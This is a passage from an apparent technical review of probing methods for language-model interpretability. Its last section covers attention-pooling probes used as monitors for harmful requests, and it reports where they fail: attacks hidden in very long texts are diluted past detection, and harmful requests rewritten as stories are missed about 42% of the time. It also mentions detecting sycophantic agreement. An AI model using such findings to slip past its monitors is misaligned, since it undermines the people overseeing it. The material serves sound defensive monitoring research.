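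Other recent results are mixed. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) took a direction from a probe for how errors spread in a model's step-by-step reasoning and added it at many strengths, over 11,556 generations, but it had no more effect than random directions. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) compared probe accuracy with the benefit of steering across the layers of speech models. The rank correlation between the two was 0.004 for speaker sex or gender in Whisper but 0.64 for age in HuBERT.

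*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that deleting a probe direction was more likely to affect a model's behavior when the direction was a better predictor. Deleting a direction that scored 0.778 made a model change its answer 4.8 percentage points less often, while deleting directions that scored 0.710 or less had no effect. One of those directions was still a statistically significant predictor. The comparison covers only three models, but it suggests that some failed interventions used weak probes.

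### A bilinear probe that goes with behaviour

*Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest link between a probe's form and a network's behaviour. The reversal curse is a common failure in which a language model learns that A is B's parent but fails to infer that B is A's child. Kim and colleagues trained 27 transformers from scratch on facts about 1,000 invented families. For half of the families, they left out who the fathers and mothers were, although other facts, such as who was whose son and husband, implied this.

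All 27 models learned the training facts perfectly. Those trained with little weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, failed on the missing facts. With more weight decay, some models got nearly 100% of them right, but others with the same setting still failed.

The researchers compared one model that could reverse relations with one that couldn't, using three kinds of probe. With $s$ and $o$ for the representations of the two people in a fact and $r$ for the relation, the probes assume

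$$W_r s + b_r \approx o \qquad\qquad s + v_r \approx o \qquad\qquad s^\top M_r\, o \approx \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the fact is true} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The first is linear, and its target $o$ comes from the last layer, just before the model names the second person. The second treats a relation as a fixed step from one person to another. The third is bilinear, like a query-key score, with one matrix per relation.

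In the model that could reverse relations, the bilinear probe scored above 95% in the middle layers. The other two probes stayed near or below 33%, the score a probe would get by using the family and the relation but not the identity of the first person. In the model with the reversal curse, all three probes did badly, even though the test used only families whose facts the model had learned completely. That model must have recalled the facts in some form that none of the probes captured.

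The bilinear form also explains how reversal could work. Since $s^\top M_r\,o = o^\top M_r^\top s$, transposing the matrix for *husband* should give a matrix for *wife*. In the successful model, the transposed matrix worked with high accuracy, and multiplying the matrices for *husband* and *mother* gave a matrix that could identify fathers. The fixed-step probe, by contrast, would have to place two siblings at the same point because they have the same father.

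The comparison between probe forms is not entirely fair. The bilinear probe had about 800,000 trained weights per relation, while the fixed step had 896. The linear probe's matrix was computed from the model's derivatives, averaged over ten examples, rather than trained. But the size of the bilinear probe can't explain why it succeeded on one model and failed on the other.

Kim and colleagues also edited the models, replacing a woman's husband with another man by briefly training one layer on the new fact. Models with and without the reversal curse learned the new fact, but only those without it also updated the facts that follow from it, such as the new husband's wife and the children's father. Across models, the best bilinear probe accuracy accounted for 94% of the variation in how well the models updated these related facts ($R^2 = 0.939$).

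This correlation doesn't show that the models use the bilinear structure. If most models either fail or succeed almost completely, two clusters of points are enough to produce a high $R^2$. Whatever made a model generalise during training could have produced both the structure and the consistent edits. Editing worked best in layers 1 to 4, while the bilinear probe worked best in layers 6 to 9. Kim and colleagues take this to mean that edits work best where the structure is still forming, but they didn't intervene on the structure itself.

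The match with attention is also a hypothesis. The paper suggests that particular heads implement the relations and proposes intervening on heads that resemble the matrices $M_r$. A head in these models has 56-dimensional queries and keys, so its query-key matrix has rank at most 56. The probe's matrices could have rank up to 896, so a single head might not be able to compute the same scores.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

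A high score from a matched probe is evidence that a component of the same form, with suitable weights, could extract the property at that layer. It also suggests where to intervene. Finding out whether matched probes better indicate what the network uses requires comparing how well matched and unmatched probes predict the effects of interventions. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* makes a similar comparison, but between directions for linear probes rather than between probes of different forms.

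A study could test many attention heads on many properties that relate two words. For each pairing of head and property, researchers would train a copy of the head, a linear probe, an MLP and a structural probe on the representations that the head receives. They would then change the property only in that head's input and record how its attention weights and the model's output respond, much as Lee and colleagues did with swaps in query-key space.

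The changes should come from a source other than the competing probes, because each probe would do best on its own edits. Researchers could copy representations from a sentence that differs only in the property. They would also need to match the size of the edits. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* does this by choosing strengths that change the model's predictions on neutral sentences equally, measured by KL divergence. This is only a partial control, because edits with equal effects on neutral text can disrupt a particular task to different degrees.

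A head can use only information it can extract, so supporters of matching should expect that if a head's well-trained copy scores low on a property, the head won't respond strongly to that property. A linear probe could score low even when the head does respond strongly, as in the agreement example. Critics should expect that many heads with high-scoring copies don't respond to the property at all, and that the copy's score is no better than an unmatched probe's at predicting which of them do. Both predictions could be right, in which case a matched probe would be useful for ruling heads out, but researchers would still have to test the remaining heads one by one.

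## Whether restricting a probe to linear functions is justified

INLP and most other edits in these experiments change a representation along directions that a linear classifier can find. Like linear probes, they rely on the assumption that networks store properties linearly, which researchers call the linear representation hypothesis. The strong version of the hypothesis is that every feature a network uses corresponds to a direction in its activations, and the weak version is that some features do.

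Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 612 papers that used the term by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. The largest group in their classification assumes the hypothesis to justify using linear tools. Lee, Canby and colleagues argue that a claim about linearity has a definite meaning only for a particular model, layer, feature and dataset, and that the weak version of the hypothesis is very hard to refute.

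A transformer's architecture only partly supports the hypothesis. Every component that reads a representation first multiplies it by a matrix, so all of them can easily extract a property that lies along one direction. This is a reason to expect networks to store properties linearly. But most of these components don't require linear storage. The query-key score is bilinear, and an MLP layer applies a nonlinear function after its first matrix, so both can respond to properties that no linear probe could extract.

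### Whether linear interfaces force linear features

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that linear storage is a necessity. Transformers pass information through what they call linear interfaces, mainly the value-output path of attention and the output matrix. A feature $f$ gives each context $c$ a value. For example, "I went to Paris" and "I visited Marseille" both have the value *France*. Saurez and colleagues call a feature communicable if several contexts share a value and if some fixed weights $\phi$ recover the value through the interface's matrix $W$:

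$$\phi^\top W\, h(c) = g(f(c)) \quad \text{for every context } c$$

Here $g$ turns the feature's values into numbers. Their theorem is that the information about a communicable feature lies in the same subspace in every context. To prove it, they set $w = W^\top \phi$, which turns the left side into $w^\top h(c)$. If two contexts have the same feature value, their representations then have the same component along $w$ and can differ only at right angles to it.

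The definition already contains most of this conclusion. A feature counts as communicable only if one set of weights decodes it linearly in every context, and $w$ is that set of weights. The theorem doesn't show that the features a transformer passes on are communicable in this sense. The definition also admits every feature whose values recur, because it allows $\phi = 0$ and $g = 0$. To exclude that case, $g$ must assign different numbers to different values.

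A linear interface can also carry a feature that is not linearly decodable. Suppose one token's representation holds both values from the agreement example, $x_1$ and $x_2$, in separate coordinates. The value-output path can copy both coordinates to another token. No linear function of the copy can tell whether the two values agree, but an MLP layer needs only two hidden units to do so:

$$x_1 x_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \text{ReLU}(-x_1 - x_2) - 1$$

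where $\text{ReLU}(z)$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and zero otherwise.

The argument is strong only at the output matrix, where nothing but a softmax follows, and there it amounts to Alain and Bengio's point about the last layer. Lee, Canby and colleagues find the same limit in two earlier proofs that language models develop linear features. Both proofs model only the final step from representation to next token, so they don't extend to the middle layers. Saurez and colleagues note that their theorem may not hold for features that act through the query-key score.

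They also derive the prediction that a word's own activations should point in the direction of its feature. To test it, they used the activations for class names as probe directions, without any training. In Llama 3 8B, the best attention head sorted descriptions of animals into six classes with 84% accuracy, and emotional sentences into six emotions with 52%, where chance is about 17%. Picking the best of many heads probably inflates these scores, but they are still evidence that many categories are roughly linear. They are weaker evidence for the theorem, because it only determines the direction that reads a feature, and a word's activations could point almost anywhere and still have the right component along $w$.

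### A network with an MLP for its output

If linear readers force a network to store information linearly, a nonlinear reader should relax that constraint. Saurez and colleagues tested this on division modulo 97, where 1 divided by 2 is 49 because 2 × 49 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. They trained a two-layer transformer with an MLP in place of the output matrix. They also trained a linear probe on the same hidden states, without letting the probe's training affect the network.

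The MLP head reached about 95% accuracy on validation data, and the linear probe about 20%. Chance is about 1%, so the probe recovered some information, but far less than the head. Networks that learn modular arithmetic often arrange the numbers in a circle, so that arithmetic becomes rotation, but this one had not. With other random seeds, some networks formed the circle, and in those runs the linear probe succeeded too.

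The experiment shows that a network with an MLP reader can store information nonlinearly but doesn't have to. The other half of the claim needs no experiment, because a linear output head with 95% accuracy would itself be a linear probe with 95% accuracy.

The result complicates probing more than its authors suggest. If a network can represent an answer in a form that its MLP head decodes but a linear probe mostly misses, a middle layer could do the same for the MLP layer that follows. The test therefore doesn't support a rule that probes of middle layers must be linear.

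### Othello-GPT and the choice of labels

A linear probe can also fail because the researcher has chosen the wrong property. The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced the model and probed its activations for whether each tile was black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes recovered the board, while linear probes did poorly. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) recounts that the original researchers took this as evidence of a nonlinear model of the board.

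Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the tile labels to "empty", "mine" (belonging to the player whose turn it was) and "yours" (belonging to the opponent). The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy across the points they probed in the network.

| Probe | Labels | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
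| Linear, on an untrained network | – | 33.9 | 37.0 |
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 62.2 | 75.0 |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 63.4 | 98.7 |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 90.9 | 99.6 |

The two-token agreement example explains the difference. Let $m$ be $+1$ for a tile that is mine and $-1$ for one that is yours, and let $t$ be $+1$ when it is Black's turn and $-1$ when it is White's. A tile is black exactly when $m$ and $t$ agree, so its colour is the product $m\,t$. An MLP can compute this product from $m$ and $t$, but a linear probe cannot. The linear probe's 75% is about what it would score if it identified empty tiles correctly and picked the colours of the others at random. Because the board fills from 4 tiles to 64, such a probe would be right about 73% of the time over a whole game.

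Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the network used these directions. They added the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations and compared the moves the network predicted with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 2.72 errors on average without the edit and 0.10 with it. They also found attention heads that attended only to the current player's moves and others that attended only to the opponent's. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe for the "mine" and "yours" labels works even on a one-layer Othello-GPT.

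The earlier method, which edited the activations by gradient descent on the nonlinear probe, did almost as well, with 0.12 errors. Interventions based on either description of the board therefore worked, so we can't use their success to choose between the descriptions. The attention heads are better evidence, because in them the network itself separates moves by player.

The linear description also doesn't explain everything the network does. In the second half of a game, the network often predicted the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the one where the probe recovered the whole board. Nanda and colleagues suspect that shortcuts are enough to find the legal moves once the board is nearly full.

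Othello-GPT shows why we shouldn't infer nonlinear storage from a failed linear probe. It also shows how hard the hypothesis could be to refute, since a researcher can always suppose that other labels would have worked. New labels therefore need support beyond a higher probe score, such as the evidence from the heads here.

### Recurrent networks that store tokens by size

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* that relabelling did not make the representations linear. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), which process a sequence one token at a time and keep a single hidden vector, to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. At the end of the input, that vector held all the information the network had about the sequence. The smallest networks, with 48 and 64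 dimensions, repeated 95% and 97% of sequences without a mistake, and the larger ones repeated essentially all of them.

The researchers first looked for a separate linear subspace for each position. They trained a rotation of the hidden vector and an assignment of the rotated dimensions to positions. They then replaced some positions' dimensions with those from another sequence and checked whether the network produced the correct mixture of the two sequences. In a second version, they looked for subspaces that stored pairs of neighbouring tokens.

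Both versions failed on the smallest networks. Csordás and colleagues then noticed that the gates of these networks, which control how much of each new token enters the hidden vector, closed gradually and together across all dimensions, so each token entered at its own scale. A single number can store several digits in the same way. In 0.372, the digits 3, 7 and 2 share one dimension and are distinguished only by their scale. To find the second digit, one must first remove the 3. A linear probe cannot do this because it can assign each answer only one unbroken stretch of the number line, and the numbers whose second digit is 7 lie in ten separate stretches (0.07 to 0.08, 0.17 to 0.18 and so on).

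To change the token at position $j$ from $A$ to $B$, they therefore added a scaled difference of learned vectors,

$$h' = h + s_j\,(e_B - e_A)$$

where the scale $s_j$ depends only on the position. The table gives the percentage of edits after which the network produced exactly the intended sequence.

| Edit | 48 dimensions | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, single tokens | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
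| Linear, neighbouring pairs | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| By scale | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

A poor search could also explain the zeros, so Csordás and colleagues ran the linear method on equally small networks that did not feed their outputs back in as inputs. It succeeded there, which makes a failed search less likely. The strong version of the hypothesis is therefore false for small GRUs. Networks with enough dimensions did develop linear subspaces, which suggests that networks store tokens by scale when they have too few dimensions. However, edits by scale also worked 94% of the time on the largest networks (bottom row), where linear edits worked perfectly, which complicates this explanation.

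It is less clear whether large language models have anything similar. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) knew of no case in which a pretrained language model stores a causally relevant variable nonlinearly. The RBF kernel probe doesn't provide one, because a linear probe with the same matrix would produce the same trees.

Part of the disagreement is about what *linear* means. Some language models place the days of the week on a circle. Lee, Canby and colleagues count this as a counterexample because a day is not a single direction, while Geiger and colleagues describe it as a linear feature with several dimensions. A linear probe can tell the days apart using a softmax with one weight vector per day, because the seven points are the corners of a heptagon.

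### What a free alignment map can fit

An intervention meant to change only one variable requires a hypothesis about where that variable is in the activations.

Causal abstraction makes that hypothesis explicit. The researcher writes down an algorithm with intermediate variables that might explain the network's behaviour. An alignment map $\phi$ then rewrites a layer's activations as an equally long list of numbers and reserves some of them for each variable. The map must be invertible. To test it, the researcher runs the network on a base input and a source input, copies one variable's numbers from the source to the base, and converts the result back:

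$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_{\text{base}}) \text{ with the variable's numbers from } \phi(h_{\text{source}})\big)$$

The network finishes its run from $h'$, and the algorithm performs the same swap on its own variable. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which their outputs match. Researchers usually restrict $\phi$ to rotations and train it to maximize this accuracy.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction the test is empty. For any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions, some alignment map makes them match on every swap of values that real inputs can produce. The conditions are:

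- There are at most countably many possible inputs, as with texts.
- No layer gives two inputs the same activations.
- At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The second condition matters here for a similar reason as in the data-processing argument about mutual information. If every input has its own activations, a flexible enough map can recover the input from them and compute any variable. By the third condition, the inverse map can then turn each mixture of variables into activations that produce whatever output the algorithm requires.

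A network that compares two values shows how this works. Let its hidden layer hold two numbers, $h = (x_1 x_2,\; x_1)$. The output layer answers "agree" if the first number is positive and ignores the second, so the comparison is already complete. Now suppose a researcher believes that this layer still keeps $x_1$ and $x_2$ apart and that the network compares them later. The following map supports that false belief:

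$$\phi(p, q) = (q,\; pq) \qquad\qquad \phi^{-1}(u, v) = (uv,\; u)$$

$\phi$ returns exactly $(x_1, x_2)$ on the four activations that occur, and it can be extended from these points to an invertible map of the whole plane. Suppose the base input is $(+1, +1)$ and the source is $(-1, -1)$. Their activations are $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, and the network outputs "agree" for both. The map turns these activations into $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. Copying the first number from source to base gives $(-1, 1)$, which the inverse map converts to $(-1, -1)$. The network now outputs "differ", as the false algorithm predicts. The algorithm's predictions are correct for all 16 pairs of inputs.

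The first number was positive in both original runs. It became negative because $\phi^{-1}$ multiplied the two values, and that multiplication is the comparison the researcher attributes to the rest of the network.

No linear map can do this. When base and source have the same first number, but the second is $+1$ in the base and $-1$ in the source, a linear map would always shift the first number by the same amount. Under the false algorithm, that number has to fall below zero when it starts at $+1$ and rise above zero when it starts at $-1$, and one shift can't do both.

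### Results on untrained networks

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train such maps. In their first task, a network receives two pairs of vectors and must determine whether the pairs are both equal or both unequal. With linear maps, a small MLP trained on this task matched the hypothesised algorithms much worse at its third layer than at earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network kept the variables. With nonlinear maps, two of the three algorithms fitted nearly perfectly at every layer. The most flexible map reached over 80% accuracy even on a network with random weights, compared with about 50% for guessing.

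In the second task, indirect object identification, the model reads a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and has to continue with *Juana*. The hypothesised algorithm has one variable, the order in which the names appear. Sutter and colleagues found maps with 100% accuracy for Pythia language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. These results go beyond the theorem, which requires a network that performs the task correctly.

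Training made simpler maps sufficient. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task around step 3,000. An eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect from the start of training, while a linear map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own. This seems to favour linear maps, though Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify that intuition formally. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may also have learned part of the task.

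The nonlinear maps did no better than about 50% on one algorithm, which just copies the first vector and computes the answer from it later. The researchers attribute this to the maps being too small. On the second task, the nonlinear map had low accuracy when the test texts used names that did not occur in training.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting choice the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores in another form, but those who allow any map can find every variable in nearly every network. This repeats the dispute over simple and strong probes. Interventions don't settle it, because they require a restriction on which maps are allowed, just as probes do.

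### Linear maps can find unused features too

Restricting alignment maps to linear functions may not be enough. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe how a linear map can join two unrelated directions. Let $d$ be a direction that separates sentences about men from sentences about women, and let $s$ be a perpendicular direction that controls whether the model continues with a singular or a plural verb. Swapping one coordinate of a linear map has the effect

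$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + p\; w^\top (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}) \qquad \text{with } w^\top p = 1$$

where $w$ is the direction that the map reads and $p$ the direction in which it writes. Choosing $w = d$ and $p = d + k s$ satisfies the condition for any $k$. Replacing a man with a woman then pushes the verb towards the plural, although no competent English model makes verbs agree with gender.

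A rotation requires $p$ and $w$ to be the same, which makes such links harder to build. They are still possible, for example along a diagonal between $d$ and $s$, and *Parasite Features* proves that rotations can produce them under stricter conditions. Other work allows more than rotations, such as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), which allows any invertible matrix.

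The gender example worked on Pythia 1B, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. No one would seriously propose that algorithm, so the researchers also examined a plausible one. To add 27 and 64, a person carries a one from the units to the tens. Llama 3.1 8B solves such sums almost perfectly, and a published benchmark suggests that the model might store the carried digit as a variable. Rotations had failed to find that variable, but the slightly more flexible maps found it.

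The two dimensions the map used looked like another false link. One direction separated sums with a carried digit from sums without one, and a perpendicular direction changed the answer by ten. For subject-verb number agreement, a genuine feature, the two directions were aligned. The researchers could also link the carry direction to changes of amounts other than ten. Deleting both dimensions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after deleting random pairs. The authors acknowledge that the model may have compensated elsewhere, but together these results are good evidence that it doesn't use this variable to add.

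### Using the network's own readers as the restriction

A less arbitrary restriction might come from the network itself. Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm under any invertible map, but deny that every such map explains its behaviour. A good explanation should also predict what the network does with new inputs, and they expect maps that use "vehicles native to how the system works" to do this. The nonlinear map that failed on new names would fail this test. But the false links in *Parasite Features* also worked on held-out examples, so testing on similar inputs is not enough.

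The architectural bottleneck principle suggests a more specific rule, that an edit should change only what a particular reader can respond to. In the example with two hidden numbers, the output layer does not use the second number. An edit restricted to the first number cannot keep $x_1$ and $x_2$ separate, so the rule would reject the false algorithm. It would also reject an edit that relied on a neuron with no outgoing connections.

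To apply the rule, researchers would have to name the component that reads the representation, take its trained weights and measure only the effect that passes through it. The permitted edits would depend on the component. For the output matrix, they would be linear, and for an attention head, they would be changes to its query or key vectors, as in the swaps by Lee, Belinkov and colleagues. For an MLP layer, they could be changes to its hidden units.

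Matching the architecture alone would not be enough. The nonlinear probe for Othello-GPT was an MLP with one hidden layer, much like the MLP layers that read the same activations, so its form was a reasonable match. Yet its results supported describing tiles as "black" and "white" rather than in the terms that the network's heads appear to use. A matched MLP probe can compute the product of two features itself, so it has the same weakness as any other flexible probe. The network's trained weights could help, because researchers could check whether any of its own hidden units respond to a tile's colour.

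The rule also has to apply to one component at a time. Together, the heads and MLP layers above a given point can respond to nearly everything in a representation, so a rule that allowed whatever any of them reads would exclude almost nothing. It would allow the link between gender and verbs, because a model needs gender to choose between *he* and *she*. To exclude that link, researchers would have to show that the component that reads gender does not affect the verb. That requires tracing paths through the network, which is much more work than training a map.

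Readers are not invertible either. A query matrix discards most of a representation, so many different edits to the representation produce the same query vector, though other heads may respond to those edits differently. Researchers would need another rule for choosing an edit, such as making the smallest change, and they can't derive that rule from the network's weights.

The most serious difficulty is that reading can take several steps. A GRU that stores tokens by scale has a linear output layer, but it updates its hidden vector before producing each token. To recover the fifth token, it runs five updates and then applies the output layer. A probe restricted to one update and the output layer might find only the first token, and would miss a code that the network demonstrably uses. Allowing the probe as many steps as the network takes would make it a copy of the network, which is too flexible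 to serve as a restriction unless its trained weights stay fixed.

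## Attention-shaped probes for monitoring language models

A monitor for harmful requests has to separate harmful texts from harmless ones, including texts unlike its training data. It doesn't have to show how the model works, so it can rely on information that the model never uses, provided that information keeps occurring with harmful requests.

Companies want such probes because they are cheap to run. A probe reuses activations that the model has already computed, whereas screening every request with a second language model could double the cost. The probe can still pass uncertain cases to a language model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, which informed the probes that Google now runs on its Gemini models.

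Monitors usually judge whole texts, so they have to turn the representations of many tokens into one score. Most of the dispute over their architecture is about how to do this.

### The attention-pooling probe

The simplest method scores every token with a learned vector $v$ and averages the scores. An attention-pooling probe also learns how much weight each token should get. With one head, the form given by Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, is

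$$f = \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j\, v^\top h_j \qquad\qquad a_j = \frac{e^{q^\top h_j}}{\sum_{j'} e^{q^\top h_{j'}}}$$

where $q$ is a second learned vector. If $q$ is zero, every token gets the weight $1/n$ and the probe is a linear probe on the average.

An attention head computes its query from a token, but the probe uses the same query $q$ for every text, so the score $q^\top h_j$ depends only on token $j$'s representation. The probe therefore uses the head's softmax weighting but not its query-key score. The similarly named attentional probe, which Pimentel and colleagues used for syntax trees, has both.

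The difference matters in the example of two tokens that agree or differ. A one-head attention-pooling probe takes a weighted average of the two values. Agreeing pairs give $+1$ or $-1$, and differing pairs fall in between, so no threshold separates the two groups. A two-head probe can separate them if one head puts nearly all its weight on the larger value and the other on the smaller. The difference between the heads' outputs is then about 0 for agreeing pairs and 2 for differing ones. A probe with several heads can therefore detect some relations between tokens without scoring any pair.

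### One decisive token in a long text

Suppose a single token gives a harmful request away. Its score $v^\top h_j$ is 1, and every other token's is 0. Suppose also that $q^\top h_j$ is 10 for the decisive token and 0 for the rest. Its attention weight is then

$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10} + (n-1)}$$

The table gives the probe's output for three text lengths. The last column gives the highest result of attention pooling within every window of ten neighbouring tokens.

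| Tokens in the text | Average | Attention pooling | Highest window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

A threshold of 0.05 works for all three methods on the short text. At 1,000 tokens, the average misses the request, but attention pooling still catches it. At a million tokens, attention pooling misses it too, because $e^{10}$ is only about 22,000 and the ordinary tokens together outweigh it.

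Taking a maximum avoids this dilution but makes false alarms more likely. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a high score, a harmless text of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of causing a false alarm, and one of a million tokens has a 63% chance.

### What happened on Gemini

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using about 3,200 examples, nearly all short. They tested the probes on other kinds of text, including attacks hidden among whole code repositories. The harmless long texts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. For each design, they trained 100 probes from different random seeds and kept the one that did best on validation data. They also used validation data to set the alarm threshold, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack.

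The table shows some of the error rates in percent. The security conversations are harmless but resemble attacks, and jailbreaks are prompts written to get a harmful request past a model's defences.

| Method | False alarms: long texts | Security conversations | Missed: short attacks | Long attacks | Multi-turn attacks | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 0.5 | 8.2 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 70.5 |
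| Linear, moving average | 13.6 | 75.4 | 11.4 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| Attention pooling | 0.0 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 2.4 |
| Attention pooling, trained on long texts | 1.2 | 4.9 | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 3.3 |
| Attention pooling, highest window | 1.2 | 11.5 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.4 |
| Highest token for each head | 7.8 | 3.3 | 15.3 | 0.4 | 30.5 | 5.2 |
| Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7 | 19.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 8.7 |

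Attention pooling beat averaging by less than four points on short attacks, and both nearly always failed on long ones. In Kramár and colleagues' results, the ordinary attention-pooling probe flagged none of the long harmless texts and missed 88% of the long attacks, as one would expect from dilution. This contradicts their statement that attention probes raise too many alarms on long texts.

Training the same design on long texts cut the misses to 1.3%, so attention pooling can handle long texts if it is trained on them. That training cost 22 times as much. Using the score of the highest-scoring window gave almost the same result after training on short texts.

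The two linear rows are the most informative for this dispute. The moving-average probe is trained exactly like the averaging probe, but at test time it mixes each token's score equally with the running average so far and takes the highest value reached. It adds no trained weights, yet it cut misses on long attacks from 99% to 2% and misses on jailbreaks from 70% to 3%. It also raised false alarms on the harmless security conversations from 8% to 75%, which would make it useless in practice. Still, the result shows that a linear probe's token scores already contained a strong signal that averaging had hidden.

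The attention rows are harder to interpret because these probes pass each token through a two-layer MLP before pooling, while the linear probes don't. An MLP probe with plain averaging would show how much the MLP contributes. Kramár and colleagues define one but don't include it in their table of main results.

Their linear probes may also have been poorly trained. In a further test on 12 public datasets with Gemma 2 9B, their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, against 0.975 for attention pooling. Logistic regression had reached 0.944 on the same datasets in an earlier study, so about four fifths of attention pooling's apparent advantage came from a badly trained baseline. Kramár and colleagues attribute the poor training to settings chosen for much larger probes.

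Changing the probe's form also helped little against some attacks. When another model rewrote harmful requests as stories, the highest-window probe missed 42% of them, and an ordinary attention-pooling probe missed 43%.

### Tasks where attention pooling did not help

*Attention Probes* (2025), an earlier study by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, compared attention pooling with probes on the average activation across tokens and on the last token's activation. It used activations from three layers each of Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B. One of its two dataset collections covered tasks such as recognising jailbreaks and sorting news by topic, and the other came from the study *Neurons in a Haystack*. EleutherAI's version of the attention probe adds a learned term to each head's scores that favours early or late positions.

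On the first collection, eight-head probes mostly beat averaging, but one-head probes gave mixed results. On the second, even one-head probes beat averaging, but eight-head probes were not clearly better than using the last token alone. This is surprising because an attention-pooling probe with a strong enough preference for late positions is a last-token probe. Training evidently did not always produce such a probe. EleutherAI concludes that attention pooling is mostly comparable to whichever of the two simple methods suits the dataset.

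The optimiser also mattered. EleutherAI trained the attention probes with AdamW and the simple probes with LBFGS. Attention probes with eight heads beat averaging probes every time when both were trained with AdamW, but only most of the time when the averaging probes were trained with LBFGS.

Later comparisons suggest that the best pooling method depends on where the evidence appears in the text. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tested several kinds of probe on Llama 3.1 8B. Recognising high-stakes conversations requires information about the whole situation. On conversations unlike the training data, logistic regression with averaging had an AUROC of 0.774, attention pooling 0.755, and the two last-token probes about 0.69.

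The probes ranked differently on sycophancy. The model's replies followed a template, and only a word near the end showed whether it had agreed with a user's false claim. The best last-token probe reached 0.879 on new data. Attention pooling was among the top three methods, and averaging ranked last. In one example, attention pooling put 38% of its weight on the decisive word.

Learned attention weights can also make a probe perform worse. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each token by its angles to a fixed set of example texts, so that a probe trained on one model can be used on another. Attention pooling did worse than averaging on these descriptions, particularly for longer replies in one of the two datasets, while the two methods were about equal on ordinary activations. Giving the rare unsafe replies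 more weight in training narrowed the gap but did not close it.

### Better weights or more parameters

A gain from attention pooling could come from weighting tokens better, from having more parameters, or from matching the way the model itself reads the text. The experiments best isolate the effect of weighting, both with the moving-average probe on Gemini and in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026). The latter uses the difference between two classes' average activations as its probe, which has the same number of parameters however it pools the tokens. Over 20 domains, the mean AUROC was 0.952 for the last token, 0.885 for the maximum and 0.853 for the average of all tokens. Averaging only the response tokens gave 0.932. None of the texts was longer than 512 tokens, so the choice of tokens can matter even when a text isn't long.

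*Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports a much larger gap in predicting the final answers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to multiple-choice questions. A probe with attention pooling was right 88.0% of the time, and a linear probe 31.9%. The paper attributes the gap to the answer being present only at particular tokens. The attention probe scored 28.2% in a control with random labels. If every question had its own random label, though, no probe could beat chance on new questions, and the control would be weak evidence about whether the attention probe's extra capacity explains its higher accuracy.

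In the bare form of the probe, extra heads can help only through the weights they give to tokens. If every head weighted all tokens equally, their value vectors would add up to a single linear probe on the average of the token activations. EleutherAI's gain from eight heads is therefore hard to attribute to the extra parameters alone, though better optimisation might account for some of it. This argument doesn't hold for probes with an MLP in front, such as the Gemini probes.

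*A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) compares three ways of combining tokens and layers in Llama 3.2 3B. The table gives F1 scores in percent. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful texts caught. ToxicChat and WildGuardMix are collections of harmful and harmless prompts.

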